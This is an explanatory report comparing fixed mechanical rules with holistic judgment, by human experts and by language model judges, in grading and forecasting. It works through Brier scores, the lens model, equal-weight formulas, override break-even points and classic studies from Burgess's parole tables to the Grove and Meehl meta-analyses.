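# When simple mechanical rules beat language model judgment in evaluation and forecasting

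## Rules, judgment and how the two are compared

A language model can grade an answer in two ways. It can read the answer and give it a single score, such as 7 out of 10. Or it can answer ten yes-or-no questions about the answer, such as whether it gives the right dose or mentions the main side effect, and ordinary code then counts the yeses. Both methods can produce a 7, but in the second, someone decided in advance that each question would be worth one point. When the model gives a single score, nobody can see how much weight each strength or fault received.

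Companies and researchers now use language models for a good deal of grading and to estimate the probabilities of future events. Both tasks can be done by formula or by overall impression, a choice researchers have studied in human experts since the 1920s. The formula has usually done as well as the expert or better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Whether this finding extends to language models depends partly on what counts as a rule and what counts as judgment, which is not obvious.

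### Mechanical rules and holistic judgment

A mechanical rule is a procedure, written down in advance, that always turns the same inputs into the same score or decision. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, treats the term as a synonym for "algorithm". *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) gives a very simple example, the Apgar score, which is the sum of the 0, 1 or 2 points a newborn gets for each of heart rate, respiration, reflex, muscle tone and color.

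An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule whose output is based on how often the outcome occurred in similar past cases, as in an insurer's tables. Many mechanical rules are not actuarial. Recht mentions eligibility for a tax credit, which depends on a hard threshold and involves no prediction. An equation can be fitted either to the outcomes themselves or to experts' past decisions, according to *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement*, which deals with medical school admissions. An equation fitted to past decisions will tend to reproduce the experts' mistakes too.

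Holistic judgment is one overall verdict, reached by weighing the evidence without a stated formula. The older literature calls it "clinical" judgment because much of the early dispute concerned psychologists and psychiatrists. Meijer and colleagues point out that an expert who explains a verdict at length may still have reached it holistically, if they weighed the evidence in their head. This matters for language models because many write pages of reasoning before they give a grade. The reasoning may be sensible, but it does not ensure that the model will give the same considerations the same weight in the next case.

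Someone still has to choose a rule's weights, and the choice can change which candidate ranks higher. Meijer and colleagues invent five candidates for a management job and rate each from 1 to 5 on an ability test, conscientiousness, biographical data and a structured interview. One candidate has 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 4; another has 4, 4, 3.5 and 2. With equal weights, the second candidate leads by 13.5 to 13. If the ability test and the interview count double, the first leads by 20.5 to 19.5. Whoever chooses the weights may choose badly, but they do so once and openly, and the same weights then apply to every candidate.

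### Collecting information and combining it

The American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* set off the modern debate, was interested only in the step that turns the facts of a case, once gathered, into a prediction. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) complain that critics keep confusing this step with the kind of data involved. A method is mechanical because of how it combines its inputs, even if the inputs themselves are subjective. A psychologist can therefore interpret test scores by impression, and a formula can use a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn".

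Another psychologist, Jack Sawyer, argued in 1966 that how information is collected deserves as much attention as how it is combined, since a clinician may observe facts well but combine them poorly. Pederson's *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (1974) sets out the resulting scheme. Collection is mechanical when rules fixed in advance leave no room for judgment, as with a standardized test or a personnel record, and clinical when somebody interviews or observes. Combination is also either mechanical or clinical. Since collection can also be a mix of both kinds, there are six methods. The names below are Sawyer's, with present-day examples added.

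| Collection | Combination by judgment | Combination by rule |
|---|---|---|
| By judgment | Pure clinical: a model reads an answer and reports "7 out of 10" | Trait ratings: a model gives ten yes-or-no verdicts and code adds them up |
| By rule | Profile interpretation: a model looks over a program's test results and gives one grade | Pure statistical: code runs the tests and computes the share that passed |
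| Both | Clinical composite: a model weighs past frequencies together with its own reading of the news and states a probability | Mechanical composite: a formula averages the past frequency with the model's probability |

Most grading by language models falls in the top row. A model judge is a language model that grades another system's output. In pointwise grading, it scores one answer at a time. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers to the same request. Either method can use a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria, sometimes weighted. The judge may answer each criterion with a yes or no, a level on an ordered scale, or a choice among unordered categories.

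When a model supplies a verdict on each criterion and code does the rest, the method is what Sawyer called trait ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source framework that works this way by default. It sends each criterion to the model in a separate request and then computes

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights),

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest of those limits. Criteria for faults carry negative weights. Suppose a rubric has three desirable features worth 3, 2 and 1 points and one fault worth −1. An answer with the first and third features and the fault scores (3 + 1 − 1) / 6 = 0.5. The model's judgment enters four times here, once for each criterion, but it has no say in the division.

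A model can read the whole rubric at once and still return one verdict per criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests judges both this way and one criterion at a time, and calls the whole-rubric mode "holistic". In Sawyer's terms, this mode is not holistic as long as code adds up the verdicts. But collecting the verdicts together risks a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences the ratings of the others, so the paper treats one criterion at a time as the primary mode. *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* makes the same distinction for hiring, separating the choice of whether to rate a candidate as a whole or aspect by aspect from the choice of how to combine the ratings.

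The bottom row of the table lists compromises between rules and judgment. Meijer and colleagues describe two that go back to Sawyer. In "mechanical synthesis", the judge's overall rating is added to the rule's total, so a candidate with 15 points and a rating of 3 scores 18. In "holistic synthesis", the judge sees the rule's total and may then change it. Setting aside the rule's answer in a particular case is called an override. Meijer and colleagues expect decision makers to prefer holistic synthesis to a pure rule, but they also expect it to be less accurate.

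The psychologist Robert Holt rejected the division of methods into clinical and statistical. As Pederson reports his argument, judgment enters at every level, including choosing the outcome to predict, the variables and the instruments, and checking the data. Holt was right about this, and it applies to a rubric too, since somebody had to think of the ten questions. But it seems less damaging to the grid than Holt supposed. A judgment made while designing a rule affects all cases alike and anyone can inspect it, whereas judgment used to combine the facts of each case can differ from one case to the next for no identifiable reason.

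### Is a language model not a rule itself?

This report classes a language model's verdicts as judgment, even though the model is a program, for three reasons. Its weighting of the evidence is not stated anywhere. Nobody fitted that weighting to the outcome in question, such as which patients return to hospital or which chemistry answers deserve a mark. The weighting can also change with the wording of the request or from one run to the next. *Autorubric* lists sensitivity to the order of the options and inconsistency across repeated runs among the known failings of model judges. *A meta-analytic perspective* calls mechanical methods "100% reproducible", a standard that model judges in ordinary use do not meet.

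However, a language model could arguably count as a mechanical rule too. Grove and Meehl classed any computer program that gives precisely reproducible predictions as mechanical, even if those predictions are not statistically optimal. A model with frozen parameters, a fixed prompt and no random sampling could meet that definition. Recht goes further and says of actuarial prediction methods, "Today, we call them AI." On this view, comparing a language model with a regression equation means comparing two mechanical rules, one of which is poorly fitted to the task.

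The objection has some force, and it shows that whether a language model counts as a rule or as judgment depends on how it is used. For example, *Autorubric* gives figures for RiceChem, a set of college chemistry answers that teaching assistants had marked criterion by criterion. GPT-4, given no marked examples, matched the assistants' verdicts 70.9% of the time. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that researchers had trained on the task, reached 86.8%. The trained RoBERTa is close to an actuarial rule, since its parameters reflect how such answers were marked before. GPT-4's verdicts were more like an outside expert's judgment, since they drew on broad training but no examples of these assistants' marking.

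A frozen model gives the same input the same grade, but it may grade a rephrased answer differently even if the content is identical, whereas a sum of ten points changes only if one of the ten verdicts does. "Holistic" therefore remains the better label for a model's overall grade. The label does not show how well the model performs. A frozen model does not get tired or bored, so it may lack some of the weaknesses that handicap human judges.

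### Scoring a forecast

The simplest forecasting rule is to predict the base rate, the share of similar cases in which the event happened. The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Take an event that happens in 30% of cases. A forecaster who says 0.3 every time incurs (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on the 30% of cases where it happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on the other 70%. The average is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time incurs 0.25 on every case, whatever happens. More generally, a constant forecast p for an event with base rate q scores

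q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), which is 0.21 here. The remainder is the penalty for missing the base rate, and it is zero only when p equals q. Recht derives the same result for any group of cases that look identical on the available data. The best forecast for the group is the rate at which the outcome occurs in it.

To beat a Brier score of 0.21, a forecaster has to distinguish cases where the event is more likely from cases where it is less likely. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 40 get a forecast of 0.6 and the event happens in 24 of them, while 60 get a forecast of 0.1 and it happens in 6. The overall rate is still 30%, but the score falls to 0.15. A forecaster who scores 0.21 on such questions has done no better than someone who forecasts 30% every time, even if the forecaster's explanations are learned.

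Finding that one number requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar, and Grove and Meehl concede that this choice is a real problem. The same patient belongs to many categories, each with its own recovery rate. Similarly, a bill before a legislature can be grouped with all bills, with those that have cleared committee, or with those the government supports. The calculation is mechanical once somebody has chosen the class, but choosing it may well require judgment.

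### Conditions of a fair comparison

Rules and judges must be compared on the same cases. Grove and Meehl excluded studies that didn't do this, including some in which clinicians could reserve judgment on a difficult patient while the formula had to predict for everyone. The same problem arises with model judges, because many grading systems let them answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch therefore compare two judges' accuracy only on the items that both scored.

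The two sides also need the same information, or at least it must be clear which side has more. Grove and Meehl accepted studies in which one side had all the information the other had, plus some extra. In practice the clinicians always had the extra information, so the formula's wins could not be credited to knowing more. A language model can have an advantage that no clinician had, because its training text may already contain the outcome of an old case.

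Neither the rule nor the judge should help determine the outcome being predicted. In a 1941 study by Wittman, psychiatric staff and a 30-item scale both predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock, and the staff later met to rate how the patients had done. Grove and Meehl infer that some contamination probably inflated the staff's hit rate, though the scale still predicted better. The modern equivalent would be testing a model judge against labels written by a similar model.

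Testing a rule on the same cases used to set its weights gives it an unfair advantage. Pederson fitted formulas to assessments of people entering Canadian government posts, in two samples of 54. For skill in human relations, one formula correlated 0.32 with supervisors' later ratings in the sample used to fit it, but 0.15 under cross-validation, which tests the weights on people not used to fit them.

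These conditions are easiest to meet when the outcome is an event, which is seldom the case in grading. The reference answer is usually a human rating, which is itself a judgment and often an unreliable one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the label for an item on an ordered scale is the average of several raters' scores, rounded to the nearest level. On a set of essays by language learners, 46.8% of those averages fell exactly halfway between two levels, so those labels depended on the convention of rounding up. A single rater matched the rounded average of the others only 51.4% of the time. On all seven sets with ordered scales, the model judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The models may share the same errors, but Rao and Callison-Burch note that noise in the labels could also produce this pattern.

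Base rates matter here as much as in forecasting. On one set of chatbot replies, a predictor that always gave the same label matched 60.0% of the human labels, while three language models judging one criterion at a time matched between 39.2% and 54.6%. On a set of long answers to everyday questions, a baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1%. No judge in the study differed significantly from that baseline, so a respectable score on that set is no evidence that a judge can tell a good answer from a bad one.

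## Theory: why a fixed formula tends to win on average, and when it should not

The best forecast for cases that look alike is how often the outcome occurs among them. Recht thinks this largely explains why formulas do so well against experts.

### Recht's derivation

A forecaster has N cases to predict. Each case has recorded data x, such as a prisoner's age group and number of convictions, and an outcome y that is 1 or 0. The forecaster makes a prediction p for each case, and a scoring function S(p, y), chosen in advance, scores it against the outcome. The forecaster's result is the average of the N scores.

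Recht adds one restriction, which he takes from Meehl: two cases with the same data must get the same prediction. The prediction can therefore be written p(x). Now sort the cases into groups with identical data. Let n(x) be the number of cases in a group and q(x) the share of them in which the event happened. Everyone in the group has the same prediction, so a share q(x) of them scores S(p(x), 1) and the rest score S(p(x), 0). The overall average is

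sum over all x of [n(x) / N] × [q(x) S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) S(p(x), 0)].

Each group's prediction appears only in that group's term, so the forecaster can choose the best prediction for each group separately. The second bracket depends on the outcomes only through the rate q(x), so for any scoring function, the best prediction for a group depends only on its outcome rate.

With the Brier score, the second bracket becomes q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². This is the earlier expression for a constant forecast, and it is lowest at p = q. If the score instead counts correct yes-or-no answers, the best policy is to answer "yes" for every group with a rate above one half and "no" for every group with a rate below it. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.1 matched the two groups' rates, so no forecasts based on that grouping could have scored better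 than 0.15.

Recht calls this "metrical determinism". Once people agree on how to measure success, the measure determines the best procedure. If the measure is an average over many cases, the best procedure is statistical, and he calls the contest between experts and formulas "a rigged game". Nobody knows q(x) in advance, so the actuary uses the rate among past cases, which works as long as the future resembles the past.

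This argument shows only that the best predictor is some function of the data. That function may not be simple, a formula fitted to past cases may not find it, and a language model may be able to compute it. A language model that read each prisoner's file and always answered with the true rate for that kind of prisoner would also get the best possible score.

The derivation also gives little practical guidance when much is known about each case. Two yes-or-no facts produce four groups, but twenty produce more than a million, and if x is the full text of a case file, nearly every case is a group of its own. The rate in a group of one is either 0 or 1, so the best prediction in hindsight is whatever happened. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar complaint in 1942, which Recht quotes. He wrote that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent is certain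 either to reoffend or not to, and someone who knew all the causes could tell which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to critics of this kind in 1952 that if every patient were unique, a doctor's past experience would be as useless as a statistician's tables.

Hill was right that both sides have to treat different cases as similar, but much depends on which differences they ignore. A regression equation typically assumes that each fact adds a fixed amount to the prediction, whatever the other facts are. A language model draws on far more text than any actuary has read and groups cases in a way nobody has written down. Recht's algebra can't show which comes closer to the true rates, so the case for formulas needs another argument, about consistency.

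### The cost of noise

Suppose a judge would give different forecasts for the same case on different days. Call the average of these forecasts m and their variance v. If the swings have nothing to do with the outcome, the judge's expected Brier score in a group with outcome rate q is

q(1 − q) + (m − q)² + v.

The first two terms are the same as for a constant forecast, with m in place of p, and the second is called the squared bias. The third is the penalty for noise, which is zero for a formula.

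Suppose q = 0.3 and a judge says 0.1 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The judge is exactly right on average, but the variance of 0.04 brings the score to 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. A crude formula that always gives 0.45 is always 0.15 too high, yet its score is 0.21 + 0.15² = 0.2325, which is lower and therefore better.

Chance also affects a formula. Weights fitted to 50 past cases would have been different with another 50, and any error from the sample stays in the formula as bias. Noise in judgment, by contrast, shrinks with averaging. The mean of k independent forecasts has variance v/k, so averaging four forecasts from the judge above would give a score of 0.22, which is better than the crude formula's. Running a language model four times costs much less than asking four doctors about every patient, so the noise argument is weaker against language models than against people, although averaging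 does not reduce errors that all the runs share.

### The lens model and judgmental bootstrapping

Psychologists have a standard way to work out how much inconsistency costs a judge. It comes from the "lens model" of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which treats both the judgment and the outcome as functions of the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the mathematics. The researcher fits one linear formula that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between ratings and outcomes, is then

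accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²),

where

- Re is the correlation between the outcome and its linear formula, a measure of how predictable the outcome is;
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them, a measure of how steadily the judge follows a linear policy;
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas;
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, which is positive if the judge picks up something valid that a linear formula misses.

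In what psychologists call judgmental bootstrapping, a formula fitted to the judge's own ratings replaces the judge. The formula is perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1, the second term vanishes, and accuracy is G × Re. Compared with the judge, the formula gains G × Re × (1 − Rs) but loses the term with C. Building it requires only the judge's past ratings, not information about outcomes.

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. All the patients had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29, the formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist had. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and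 tested them on the rest, they still predicted better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

The average improvement was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31, and the lens equation shows why. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Perfect consistency added about 0.072 to accuracy, but dropping everything nonlinear subtracted about 0.046. The psychologists had noticed something real that the formulas missed, but it added less accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

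Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical formula, and a formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the noise, so the formula had less noise left to remove and more accuracy to lose. Something similar may hold for a language model's averaged verdicts, but repeated runs of one model may not differ in the ways that 29 people do.

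Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens-model results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. Judges had a mean accuracy of 0.55, against 0.64 for formulas fitted to their judgments. The gap tended to be wider when judges had less experience, when experimenters supplied the cues, and when the cues overlapped little. The 0.64 somewhat overstates the formulas' accuracy, because it comes from multiplying G by Re and not from tests on new cases. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) also concluded that such models are more accurate than both novices and experts, though they evaluated only linear models.

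Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) go further in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*. They divide a judgment into a random part, a part that a linear formula can predict, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition, and they report that only the linear part is related to outcomes. That seems a little too strong, because C was positive for Goldberg's typical psychologist and averaged 0.05 across the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, so intuition did contribute something in these studies, though usually not much.

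### Improper linear models

One possible explanation of bootstrapping is that the formula applies the expert's knowledge without the expert's lapses. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), tested this by asking whether the expert's weights were better than arbitrary ones. A "proper" linear model has weights chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible, while an "improper" one gets its weights some other way, such as from intuition, a judge's past ratings or a decision to weight everything equally. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, chose the size of each weight at random but fixed its sign, so that a higher test score, say, always counted in a student's favor. They built 10,000 such models for each of five data sets. The table gives the correlations with the outcome.

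| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula fitted to each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
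| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

On average, random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights. The experts contributed mainly by knowing which facts mattered and in which direction. Equal weights beat the judges on every task, although the 0.19 for later faculty ratings comes from only 23 students. Equal weights also beat regression on three of the four tasks where Dawes could compare them. The exception was Goldberg's data, which had 861 patients for 11 predictors. The grade predictions had only 90 students for 10 predictors, and Dawes reports that regression needs at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights on new cases.

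The true rule for the ellipses was not linear. Experimenters computed each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and grayness in pairs and adding the products. Adding up the three features still gave a correlation of 0.97 with those values.

A small example shows why equal weights lose so little accuracy. Suppose two predictors, A and B, are rescaled to have the same spread and have a correlation of 0.5. The best possible formula is 2A + B, which has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome. The equal-weight sum A + B has a correlation of 4.5 / √(3 × 7) = 0.98 with 2A + B, so its correlation with the outcome is 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49. Weighting A and B equally, when A should get twice the weight, therefore lowers the correlation by only 0.01. The loss is small because people who are high on A tend to be high on B too, so they rank near the top under either formula.

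The loss from equal weights grows as the correlation between A and B falls. Equal weights give an accuracy of 0.47 if A and B are uncorrelated and 0.43 if their correlation is −0.5. Giving B the wrong sign does far more damage. With the original correlation of 0.5, using A − B lowers accuracy to 0.09.

The two job candidates in the earlier example swapped ranks when the weights changed because each was strong where the other was weak. Such reversals can matter a lot to the people involved, but they barely affect accuracy over a large pool if the predictors mostly rise and fall together. This suggests that a rubric's choice of criteria usually matters more than the points attached to each, except when criteria conflict, as thoroughness and brevity may.

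### Rules under changing conditions

A formula's consistency can become a weakness when the world changes. Recht warns that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as populations shift, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Dawes and colleagues answer that people can refit a rule as new outcomes come in, while few clinicians go back years later to check their own predictions. This answer is sound, but it depends on someone actually refitting the rule.

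If nobody knows how conditions will change, a simple linear formula may be safer than a flexible one. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two when a formula moves from an old setting to a new one, such as another hospital. It assumes that the best prediction in each setting is the sum of a linear part, which stays the same, and a nonlinear part, which may change. The flexible formula includes both parts as learned in the old setting, while the linear formula uses only the shared part.

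In the simplest case, the nonlinear pattern survives in the new setting at a fraction a of its old strength. The linear formula leaves the pattern out, which adds an error proportional to a². The flexible formula includes it at full strength, which adds an error proportional to (1 − a)². If a = 0.4, these are 0.16 and 0.36, so the linear formula is more accurate even though part of the pattern remains. The two errors are equal at a = 1/2. A flexible formula often has a larger estimation error too, because more must be estimated from the same data, and this raises the threshold. If the extra estimation error is a fifth of the pattern's original average squared size, the linear formula is more accurate, under some further assumptions, whenever a is below 0.6.

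The result depends on the change being confined to the nonlinear part of the relationship. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula also goes wrong if the linear part shifts, and that discarding a stable nonlinear pattern only reduces accuracy. They compare fixed formulas with each other, so their result helps in choosing a formula but does not show that a formula will beat a judge. They attribute the record of formulas against experts to using one procedure consistently, whether or not it is linear.

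### Broken legs and the break-even point for overrides

Even a good rule will sometimes give an obviously wrong answer. In Meehl's example, which Recht retells, a table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should put the chance near zero. In terms of Recht's derivation, the observer knows a fact that is missing from x and that places this Friday in a much smaller group with a very different rate.

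Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things. But he wanted someone to count how often they are right when they say that a case is different. For yes-or-no questions the count is simple. Suppose a person overrides the rule in a share s of all cases, and the rule would have been right in a share h of those. Only one other answer is available, so the override is right exactly when the rule is wrong, in a share 1 − h. Accuracy therefore changes by

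s(1 − h) − sh = s(1 − 2h).

Overriding helps only if h is below one half, meaning that the override is right in more than half of the overridden cases.

Suppose a rule is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person overrides it in 10, including 6 where it was right. The overrides correct 4 mistakes and introduce 6, so accuracy falls to 78%. The person did have some insight, because the rule was right in only 60% of the cases they picked, compared with 82% of the rest. But overrides improve accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. The better the rule, the harder it is to find such a set of cases. If a rule is right 80% of the time, its errors must be more than two and a half times as common among the overridden cases as they are overall. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than ten times as common.

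The threshold of one half applies only when there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With more than two answers, an override can replace one wrong answer with another, so it has to be right more often than the rule would have been in the same cases. The threshold also moves when one mistake is worse than the other. If failing to admit a suicidal patient is nine times as bad as admitting someone needlessly, overriding a verdict of "safe" is worthwhile once the risk is above 10%, although a well-designed rule would already use that cutoff. For probabilities under the Brier score, the threshold is the midpoint between the old and new forecasts, so moving a forecast from 0.9 to 0.1 helps if the event happens in fewer than half of such cases.

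A broken leg is easy to recognize, and its effect on moviegoing is obvious. Most reasons for overriding a rule are weaker, such as a feeling that an applicant is unusually determined. Dawes and colleagues report that in the few settings researchers had studied by 1993, people who could adjust a formula's output did worse than the formula alone.

### Where judgment has the advantage

Judgment has a theoretical advantage over a rule when the judge knows important facts that the rule leaves out. In a 1989 study that Dawes and colleagues discuss, a critical care doctor who had examined the patients and taken their histories predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. This does not show that the doctor was better at combining facts, because the formula could have included the doctor's observations too. Dawes and colleagues note that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted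 survival in intensive care better than such judgment did. The judge's advantage lasts longer when the relevant facts are too rare or too varied to list in advance. A language model that reads the day's news may have this kind of advantage over a base rate.

A lack of past cases also favors judgment, because nobody can compute a rate or fit a regression without past outcomes. But an equal-weight formula can still work, since it needs only a list of relevant facts and whether each one should raise or lower the score. Judgment becomes hard to replace when nobody knows one or the other. Dawes describes how researchers used an equal-weight formula in the 1970s to settle a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should carry. Policymakers said they cared about stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three, and the researchers weighted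 the ratings equally. They found a bullet that had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

Finally, some questions have no short list of possible answers. Meehl limited his claim to questions that do, and thought clinical expertise indispensable for the others. An answer that nobody has thought of has no outcome rate. Given suitable data, a rule could in principle tell whether a proof contains a gap, but it could not tell how to repair the gap, because someone has to come up with a repair before anyone can score it.

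Recht also objects to using averages at all. A doctor or a trial judge may consider benefits to the person in front of them that no average score includes, and that person cares more about their own case than about the average. Metrical determinism applies here too, because a formula's better average is not a sufficient reason to prefer it if the average is the wrong measure of success.

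## Studies comparing human experts with formulas

### Burgess's parole study

In 1926, inmates escaping from an Illinois prison murdered a deputy warden. Police found letters in his office showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favors. The governor appointed a commission to examine the parole system, as Stevenson and Cox recount in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026). Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, served on the commission, and its 1928 report included his formula for predicting who would violate parole. Grove and Meehl believe his study was the first to compare a formula with expert forecasts of behavior.

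Burgess used the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons, applying a method described in *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955). He sorted the men by 21 facts, such as type of offense, number of associates and nationality. A man got one point for each fact on which his category had a lower violation rate than the men as a whole. Burgess then added up the points and tabulated how often men with each score had violated parole. In his table, which covers 1,000 of the men, 1.5% of the 68 men with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with 2 to 4 points.

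Prison psychiatrists had also made predictions. Meehl's 1954 book, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives results for two of them, but Grove and Meehl later mention three.

| Who predicted | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's score | 76% | 69% |
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Another psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

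The psychiatrists seem to have been better than the formula at predicting success and worse at predicting failure, but this depends on the formula's cutoff. Burgess's figures match a cutoff of six points, with failure predicted for the 110 of 1,000 men in the table who scored six or fewer. If the cutoff were nine points, the formula would predict failure for 397 men. It would be correct for 86% of its predicted successes and 51% of its predicted failures, at least matching each psychiatrist on both measures. The psychiatrists also had an advantage because they could call a case doubtful. Burgess did not report how often they did this, so their overall accuracy can't be calculated.

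The formula did not predict very well either. Of the 1,000 men, 285 violated parole, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right in 71.5% of cases. With a cutoff of six points, the formula was right in 75.7%, which is about 15% fewer errors. Schuessler reports that 22 published tables of this kind reduced errors by 16% on average. The formula looks better if each group's violation rate is used as the predicted probability, which gives a Brier score of 0.158, compared with 0.204 for always predicting the base rate.

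Even these figures somewhat overstate the formula's accuracy, because Burgess set the points using the outcomes of men in the same sample. Grove and Meehl consider this problem negligible, partly because they believe expert opinion had decided which facts were favorable. Schuessler's account contradicts that belief, but the overstatement may still have been small because the sample was large and the facts were weighted equally.

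Changing conditions also made the parole prediction tables less accurate. Illinois researchers published a new table in 1938, based on 9,000 cases. Within two years, parolees at every score were violating parole less often than it predicted. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin then found a way to update the table annually, using results from each group's first year on parole. He also showed that 12 facts predicted violations as well as Burgess's 21.

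Knowing the prisoners well didn't give people an advantage over Burgess's formula. In 1934 Ferris Laune asked several inmates for their hunches about the parole prospects of 150 men they knew. When Ohlin and a colleague checked 110 of these cases years later, the hunches had been slightly less accurate than the formula, and neither was much better than predicting from the overall rate.

### Meehl's review and the studies behind it

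By 1954 Meehl had found 16 to 20 comparisons, depending on how strict the selection was. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception, a 1953 study, as a tie because its authors had inflated their test statistics.

In one of the best-known comparisons, Theodore Sarbin studied predictions of college grades for 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation based on earlier students. The university's counselors had the same two numbers, further test scores, an eight-page personal record and an interviewer's notes, and they also interviewed the student. For the 73 men, the counselors' predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with grades, against 0.45 for the equation. For the 89 women, the correlations were 0.69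 and 0.70. Meehl treated the result as a tie, while Grove and Meehl later described the difference for men as significant. Either way, the counselors did not predict grades better than the equation, despite having more information.

In a larger study by Melton, 14 counselors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen immediately after interviewing each one for 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven counselors were less accurate than a two-variable equation. The other three were more accurate, but by margins that could have been due to chance. At Harvard in 1936, an equation was more accurate than two of three members of the dean's office. The third was more accurate than the equation, but with 100 students the difference was not statistically significant.

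Meehl was more cautious about these studies than his reputation suggests. He noted that nearly all of them predicted success in school or training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. Only five reported results for individual clinicians, so the averages might have hidden a few consistently good ones. Finding them would require following the same clinicians over time, since the best performer in a single study may have been lucky.

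### The meta-analyses

Grove and colleagues looked for studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted health or human behavior and reported the accuracy of at least one human judgment and one mechanical prediction. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, and took the median difference within each study as its result. They counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By this standard, Grove and Meehl report that formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, about as accurate as humans in 64, and less accurate in 8. Some later accounts give a smaller share of studies favoring formulas because the full paper, published in 2000, includes several analyses, with shares ranging from 33% to 47%.

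The experts' training and experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the formulas. Among the formulas, weighted linear equations did best and simple unweighted sums did less well, a result less favorable to equal weights than Dawes's. Grove and Meehl also argue that ties should count in favor of formulas, since formulas usually cost less than experts. That argument is weaker when the alternative is a language model, which is also cheap to use.

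The eight studies in which clinicians beat the formula had nothing obvious in common, though Grove and Meehl had hoped they would reveal areas where clinicians excel. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information, and concluded that there were "no clear, replicated, robust examples" of superior informal judgment in the research.

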